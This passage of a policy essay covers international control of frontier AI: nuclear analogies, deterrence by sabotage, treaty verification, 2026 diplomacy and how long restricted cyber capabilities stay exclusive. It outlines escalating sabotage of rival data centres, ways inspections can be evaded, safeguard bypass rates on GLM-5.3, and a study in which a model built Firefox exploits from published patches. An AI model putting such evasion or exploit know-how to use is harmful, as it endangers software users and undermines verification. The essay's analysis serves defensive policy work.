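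The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with existing bombs banned and destroyed before inspections began. Either order left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviet Union, which was already working on a bomb in secret. Soviet leaders also refused to give up their veto and regarded foreign inspectors as spies. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, which did little to reassure them. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent.

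The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons. The other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine had it in the early 2020s: the original five, India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it.

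The worst inspection failure under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was in Iraq, a member state where inspectors looked only at sites the government had declared. The IAEA visited those sites regularly, but inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency has since gained wider rights to search for undeclared work in countries that agree to them.

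### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Nuclear inspectors mostly track quantities of material. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so its inspectors try to notice when that much goes missing. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. A government therefore cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model the way it can prove that it has destroyed a missile, by cutting it up in front of inspectors. An agreement works much better if states make it before a dangerous model exists.

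A civilian AI product and a dangerous one may also be the same model. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while bombs typically use about 90 per cent, and inspectors can tell the two apart with an instrument. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, however, are one model with different safeguards, so an inspector who examined only the weights would find no difference.

Building an AI system doesn't require mining anything, but it does require chips, which may be easier to control than nuclear goods. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the nuclear goods under international export controls each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He also expected the largest training run possible in 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts of electricity,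 as much as a city of a million people, and a site using that much power is hard to hide.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States may restrain each other without a formal agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power can safely try to dominate the others through AI, because its rivals would wreck the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

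The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the rival project. It could then secretly spoil a training run or make chips fail more often, and after that openly attack the computers or their power supply. Next it could bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, which would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, they want rivals to make these steps clear to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections, which would let a rival tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

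Deterrence works only if the threat is large and likely enough. Suppose that success in a bid for dominance is worth V to a state, that a wrecked project costs it C, and that rivals detect and disable the project with probability s. The bid is a bad bet when

(1 − s)V < sC, or s > V / (V + C).

A state that launches a nuclear attack risks enormous losses. If it would lose ten times what it stands to gain, a 10 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. But if a state seeking dominance through AI risks only a data centre, and dominance is worth ten times as much to it, rivals need a better than 91 per cent chance of stopping it to deter the attempt.

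Rivals probably could not be that reliable. METR's staff, working inside Anthropic with its consent, could only roughly estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. Foreign spies would have worse evidence for judging when a project had become intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend covert attacks, partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which gives a saboteur cover. But a state that blames a software bug for the failure will fix it and carry on, undeterred. Sabotage is probably too late once training has finished, because copies of the weights may be anywhere. A missile strike on a nuclear power's data centre could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

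*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the abilities it would ban and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. But the paper's own proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, depends on much the same knowledge of rivals' secret work. MAIM may be most useful as leverage, since a state that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in.

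The second part of the strategy, non-proliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track chips as they track fissile material and protect weights like other sensitive secrets, while AI companies would screen for malicious use. Rival states could agree on this more easily, because none of them wants terrorists to have such tools. But it fails if any one of these rivals publishes the weights of a strong enough model.

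### Four institutions built on access to chips

Belfield sets out four institutions that could grow from existing ones over years or decades. Each uses access to advanced chips as the reward for taking part.

| Institution | What it would do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Developers planning a run above about 10^26 computing operations would notify the government, assess the risks, allow audits and pass tests before release | Better training methods reach the same ability with less computing |
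| International AI Agency | Set common standards, inspect data centres and spread the benefits of AI | It has no power over a state that keeps it out |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Let a country import advanced chips only if the agency has certified its regulation | It weakens as excluded countries learn to make their own chips |
| Allied project | The United States, its allies and companies would train the largest models together in guarded facilities | Rivals may see an attempt at dominance and sabotage it |

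The agency would have two tasks, like the IAEA, which is required by its statute to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to prevent military use. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to it.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have said that governments do not agree on the danger, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply evidence about the danger, that training needs huge physical installations even if its product is a file, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. His reply about physical installations is the strongest, but it covers only training. Once someone has stolen or published a model's weights, the agency would have to look for a file. Belfield also concedes that all four institutions he discusses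 make much less sense if developers come to rely less on computing power.

Another problem is that Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase of the allied project. By then, China would have spent years facing an alliance designed to stay ahead of it. An offer of inspections and shared benefits would probably seem more sincere if it came at the start.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

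*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help states check on each other if they agreed to stop the most dangerous work. Eight concern secret projects, twelve concern companies that have declared themselves, five concern declared chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. The table lists ten of the most important and describes in general terms how each can miss a violation.

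| Mechanism | What it observes | Readiness | How it can miss a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | Secret projects, through the people in them | Usable now | The team is small and loyal |
| Intelligence gathering | Communications, hiring and chip rentals | Usable now | A small project leaves few traces |
| Interviews with researchers | What experts have worked on since the ban | Usable now | People lie |
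| Short-notice searches | Buildings, files and computers | Treaty precedent, never used | Someone warns the site |
| Resident auditors | Daily work inside a known company | Precedent in nuclear plants | The work moves elsewhere |
| AI review of code | Forbidden methods in a company's programs | Adaptable from existing tools | The reviewer never sees the real code, or the code fools it |
| Review of large training runs | New methods that came from secret research | Needs development | The run takes place on unmonitored chips |
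| Monitoring of requests to models | People or AI agents using a model for forbidden research | Filters exist, but proof of full coverage does not | Users disguise the work |
| Chips that run only approved models | Which model a chip is running | Needs development | Someone breaks the lock, as has often happened with copy protection |
| Tests of finished models | Unexplained jumps in ability | Usable, but only as a warning | The owner hides the model |

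Some of the older methods have good precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member country demand a search of any site in another member country at short notice, and the other country can't refuse, but no country has ever used this right.

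Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He cites an analysis of the methods behind two strong models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. There is no known way to find every installation that small. But a method that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, so a cheat would eventually want to test it on a big cluster. If inspectors review all training on big clusters, the cheat has to either reveal the method or forgo the large test.

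Researchers could expose any secret project today, because perhaps tens of thousands of them worldwide have the relevant skills and any of them could talk. Exposure will become less likely as AI systems take over the research, since a secret project would then need chips but few people. An agreement would therefore be easier to verify if states reached it sooner.

### Checking one data centre

Suppose a treaty forbids any unapproved training run above 10^26 operations. A company declares a data centre with 20,000 chips and says that it uses them only to run approved models for customers. Inspectors could check this in four steps:

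1. Count the chips. They compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records, and the site's electricity use with what 20,000 chips would draw.
2. Work out how long a forbidden run would take. If each chip usefully performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, all of them together perform 8 × 10^18. The run would take 10^26 / (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. On a tenth of the chips it would take about four years.
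3. Check the work. The operator keeps a log of every job, sealed with a digital fingerprint so that nobody can change it later. Inspectors pick entries at random and repeat those jobs on a machine they trust. If a tenth of the entries are false, 44 checks have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, because 0.9^44 is about 0.01.
4. Look for work missing from the log. Belfield describes one method, in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to random chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with something undeclared, and the auditor learns nothing about what that is.

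The sampling takes little work, because 44 checks are enough whether the log has a thousand entries or a billion. Ensuring that the log is complete is much harder, and Scher warns that monitoring chips this way still needs substantial research.

A company could still try to cheat by diverting a tenth of the chips at each of ten such sites, which would bring the run back down to 145 days. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained time across all sites. Training also increasingly consists of a model answering practice problems, which resembles ordinary service to customers. A little extra training, far below the threshold, can give an approved model a forbidden skill. Even a perfect inspection of a site would show only that no large run had taken place there.

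### How inspection spreads secrets

Inspectors must examine the code to decide whether a training run uses a forbidden method, and that code may contain a short idea that they can remember and take home. Inspections can also be a cover for spying, as the Soviet Union feared in 1946. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Saboteurs could also use a list of declared data centres to find targets.

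Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect the code on site and report only whether it complied, though they call this speculative. Yes-or-no reports reveal little, since a thousand of them contain at most 1,000 bits, compared with 24,000 in a 3-kilobyte description of a method. But a single answer can be valuable if the inspecting state chooses the question. A rival that asks whether the code uses method X may learn from the answer that X is worth trying. The treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance.

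Both sides would also have to trust the AI inspector. The host would fear that the inspector would send out more than its verdict, and the other states would fear that the host had tampered with it or that the code under review could be written to trick it. The two sides could build the inspector together and run it on a sealed machine, but they would need to start well before the treaty takes effect.

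### Sharing the benefits

Countries that give up a technology expect something in return. For AI, that could be money, new medicines, defensive tools, computing power, supervised use of the best models or a say in how their holders use them. How much a country expects depends on what it gives up. A state with no AI industry might accept cheap access, while one asked to abandon its own leading programme would probably demand real power, such as a veto over the most dangerous uses.

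Holders' promises to share are hard to believe. Access through a company's service is easy to withdraw, as allied governments learned from the American order of June 2026. A holder has a reason to keep its word as long as its partners' restraint, markets and chip factories are worth more to it than what it gives up by sharing. But a holder with a decisive advantage, which is what worries partners most, would no longer need them and would have less reason to keep its promise.

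States can reduce this problem by exchanging benefits and restraint in small steps, so that neither side ever gives much more than it has received. They can also deposit money that a violator would lose. Neither method would restrain a holder that no longer needed money or partners. The most credible benefit is a copy of the weights, because nobody can take it back, but providing one creates another holder. Splitting control of the system, so that it runs only when several states supply their parts of a digital key, might avoid both problems. The states would have to set this up before any of them could do without the others.

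### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

In September, Finland and Norway led a call for mandatory testing of the strongest models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters, and the number of countries had passed 30 by October. The call also proposed exploring a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a dangerous threshold. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but doubts the need for the institution. He would prefer a network of many expert bodies, like the internet's technical organisations, so that governments stop depending on companies for evidence. Such a network could handle tests and standards well, but a ban would also need a body with the authority to declare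 that a state had broken it.

On 9 November, President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but its list of companies left out Japan's Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks.

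The signatories promise common methods of evaluation, shared alerts about serious incidents and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training, and to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no common limit on risk, forbids no particular system and creates no inspectors. Its commitments on shutdown and incident reports could still be useful, because two of the leading developers have accepted them. But the United States and China, which did not sign, have jurisdiction over most of the world's computing power for such models.

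At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged UN members to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested they begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, a modest version of the peaceful technology offered under the nuclear treaty.

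A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, but it may be enough to agree on how to test models and report incidents. American support looks uncertain. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that in September President Trump brought company leaders together to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade Washington and Beijing.

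## How long a lead lasts and how to use it

Treaties take years to negotiate, and restricted AI capabilities have recently stayed exclusive for only a few months. In practice, restriction provides lead time, the period between a capability's first appearance in a restricted system and its wide availability. That time is valuable only if people use it to fix the weaknesses the capability would let others attack.

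### How to measure a lead

Testers can estimate lead time from open-weight models. They run a new open-weight model and older closed models on the same tests, then find the earliest closed model that performs as well as the new one. The time between the two release dates is the lag. If an open-weight model from June does as well as a closed one from February but worse than one from April, it lags by four months.

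The measured lag depends heavily on the tests used. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had practised cyber tasks during training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's two-month-old Fable 5. On that test alone, Z.ai had no lag. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of many cyber benchmarks and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. A developer can train for one kind of task and catch up there first, so a lag measured on a single benchmark is weak evidence of the overall lag.

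A particular closed model can also stay ahead for longer than the latest published lag suggests. Developers use their models internally before announcing them, so their private lead is longer than the measured lag. The lag is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, and it grows until the next one does.

### The British study of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the most careful measurement so far. AISI tested the two strongest open-weight candidates at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. Eighteen of the tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required more than ten years of experience in the field. AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", its 32-step network attack,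 and used its usual token limits throughout.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Result on the network | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost per narrow task | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |
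| Cost of a full network run | $46, against $85 for either Opus model | $1.19, against $85 |

The costs per task include only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The American testing centre CAISI independently found the same lag in GLM-5.2's cyber skills. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI also judged the model's overall ability similar to that of a model from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was further behind in general than in cyber.

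The lag of 4 to 7 months is for GLM-5.2. V4-Pro's lag was longer on the network, where it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not the best of its time. AISI also notes that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune them, that the network had no active defenders, and that the costs come from advertised prices. The results apply only to cyber skills, and AISI said it could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

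The fall in cost matters because it lets an attacker make more attempts. One network run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 71 runs with V4-Pro. Extra attempts help much less if the cheaper model gets stuck at the same step every time.

### When open-weight models reached the level of Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one would match it between August and November 2026. With the older lag of 6 to 10 months, that would happen between October 2026 and February 2027.

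Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first, in July, but fell short of Mythos Preview. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, up from step 11 for GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview had reached step 22 in April, and the best American models of July reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 also failed to complete any of the exploits in that test.

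GLM-5.3 is a disputed case. Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks of safety tests and then published them. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models able to build complete exploits on their own, as Mythos Preview could, "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had predicted this spread. Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview, because counting back six or seven months from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview.

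The clearest match was Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot put it on sale in October and published its weights in November, four to five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new simulated networks with stronger security than "The Last Ones". *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) says Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be luck. Each successful attack cost about $42, and Kimi never refused. Neither model solved AISI's hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had solved.

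AISI compared Kimi with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview at attacking networks, an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview existed by November, seven months after the announcement. The July estimate therefore held up well for network attacks. It is less clear whether the estimate held for writing exploits, the skill that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, because the December tests measured attacks on whole networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that open-weight models will match the closed models of late 2026 during 2027.

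### What shortens or lengthens a lead

A rival can sometimes catch up without a new large training run. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which was two months older. The improvement came from further training, which usually takes far fewer chips than building a base model and is much harder to prevent with export controls.

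Better methods also make any fixed level of ability cheaper to reach. If the cost of training a model to a given level fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that costs $300 million today would cost $100 million in a year and about $11 million in three. The leader may spend more every year to stay ahead, but the number of organisations that can afford last year's capability keeps growing. Distillation shortens the lead further by sparing rivals some of the research.

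Scarce chips lengthen a lead. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argues in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that Chinese developers lack the most advanced chips and enough data to compete at the frontier. Judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro, these shortages delay developers by months rather than years. Secrecy also adds some time, especially when it keeps a model's rarest skills out of rivals' training data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at the hardest exploits. That would make sense if Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, whose classifiers block most requests for exploits.

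Long attacks may stay out of reach for longer than narrow tasks because small weaknesses compound. A model that completes each step of a 32-step attack with 99 per cent reliability finishes the whole attack about 72 per cent of the time, while a model with 97 per cent reliability per step finishes only 38 per cent of the time. A test of single steps would barely separate the two models. Another explanation, from the newsletter Import AI (2026), is that open-weight models can look strong on familiar tasks but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones.

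AISI could not tell whether the open-weight models stalled because they lacked a particular cyber skill or lost track of a long plan. It also treated the longer lag on networks as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched a closed model on whole networks within four to five months, so defenders should not count on extra time for long attacks.

### What defenders found and what they fixed

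Anthropic's partners used their early access to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That figure counts only discoveries. Somebody still has to confirm that each flaw is real, write and test a repair, and publish it, and then users have to install it. AI has sped up the first of these steps much more than the last.

Wide availability also helps defenders. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai used its model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Of these flaws, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old, so human reviewers had missed them for decades. Anyone with the model's weights can now look for more.

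A published repair can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Security engineers use the term "patch gap" for the time between publishing a repair and delivering it to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how dangerous this had become. They gave GLM-5.3 the repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped. The model had to build a web page that would steal a file from any Firefox user who opened it.

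It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the work. But the researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments, which few amateurs could do. The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

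Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but if a fix waits the full week, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit could still have five days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to users faster. Keeping the code private helps less than it used to, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out Windows fixes from the finished program.

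### How much protection a lead buys

Suppose that defenders repair half of the remaining exposed systems every h months. After a lead of t months, the share they have protected is

1 − 0.5^(t/h).

| Lead | Half repaired every 6 months | Half repaired every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 37.0% | 60.3% |
| 7 months | 55.5% | 80.2% |
| 10 months | 68.5% | 90.1% |

Doubling the speed of repairs protects as many systems as doubling the lead. A holder with a four-month lead and fast repairs protects more systems than one with a seven-month lead and slow repairs. This favours spending on repair, because a holder can pay for engineers but can't decide when a rival will catch up.

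If defenders spend the first two months of a four-month lead choosing partners and confirming flaws, they have only two months left for repairs and protect only about 21 per cent of systems at the slower rate. Each extra month of repairs also protects fewer systems than the one before, falling from 10.9 per cent of systems in the first month to 3.9 per cent in the tenth.

The formula overstates how well a lead protects old equipment. If nobody can update a fifth of the systems, a four-month lead protects about 30 per cent of the total at the slower rate, and an unlimited lead protects at most 80 per cent. Systems that can't be updated need another remedy, such as disconnection from the internet. Newer models will also find flaws that Mythos missed, so defenders have to start again with each generation. The most useful repairs remove a whole class of flaw at once, including flaws that nobody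 has found yet. Supporting such repairs is one of three purposes of Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source software.

### Adapting to wide availability or restricting for longer

Z.ai argues for adapting. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company wants strong defensive tools to reach open-source developers and small security teams, not only the customers of a few closed developers. These open-source developers and small teams often maintain widely used software without a security budget, and some would never qualify for a restricted programme.

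In early autumn, the researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. He judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence of harm. Later in October, a wave of critical flaws emerged, including one in the software platform GitLab, and people began to call it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept his view but admitted to being nervous about it. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repair.

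A quiet month was weak evidence, because attackers need time to build tools and victims often discover a break-in late. "Black October" is also ambiguous, because many of the disclosures may have come from defenders using the same models to find flaws first, and Lambert does not trace the wave to GLM-5.3. He is right that an exploit is only part of an attack. In the Firefox case, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

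The argument for longer restriction is that defenders were still far behind on repairs when the lead ended. Restricting each new generation of models for a while is also useful, even though every capability eventually spreads, because it gives defenders another few months to work on the latest flaws. But this works only if the defenders who need the model can use it during those months.

For software, there is a stronger case for restricting access briefly and repairing flaws quickly. Once an open-weight model performs a function about as well as the holder's model, the holder should relax its limits on that function, because by then they mostly burden honest users. It should keep the limits on whatever its model still does better. Two models can get the same scores on a few simulated networks without being equally capable, so the holder should also compare them on the specific function it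 plans to release.

### Harms that have no quick repair

This approach works only if a patch exists. Software makers can write one in days and send it to millions of machines. A broken encryption method also has a replacement, but moving every system to the new one takes longer than any recent lead has lasted.

Defending against biological threats is much slower. Drug companies had the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators approved the first rigorously tested vaccine that December. A year later, about half the world's population was still not fully vaccinated. That response was extraordinarily fast, but it would have been far too slow for a pathogen designed to spread faster and kill more people. A lead of four to seven months would not even have covered the vaccine's development.

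Some defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling good masks and cleaning the air in public buildings, don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. They take years to build and pay for. A developer whose model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would therefore have to withhold that capability until such defences exist, not just for a few months. In the meantime, governments would have to stop other developers from publishing the weights of a similar model. AISI's measurements don't show how long they would have, because they cover cyber skills, and the lag in biology could be shorter or longer.
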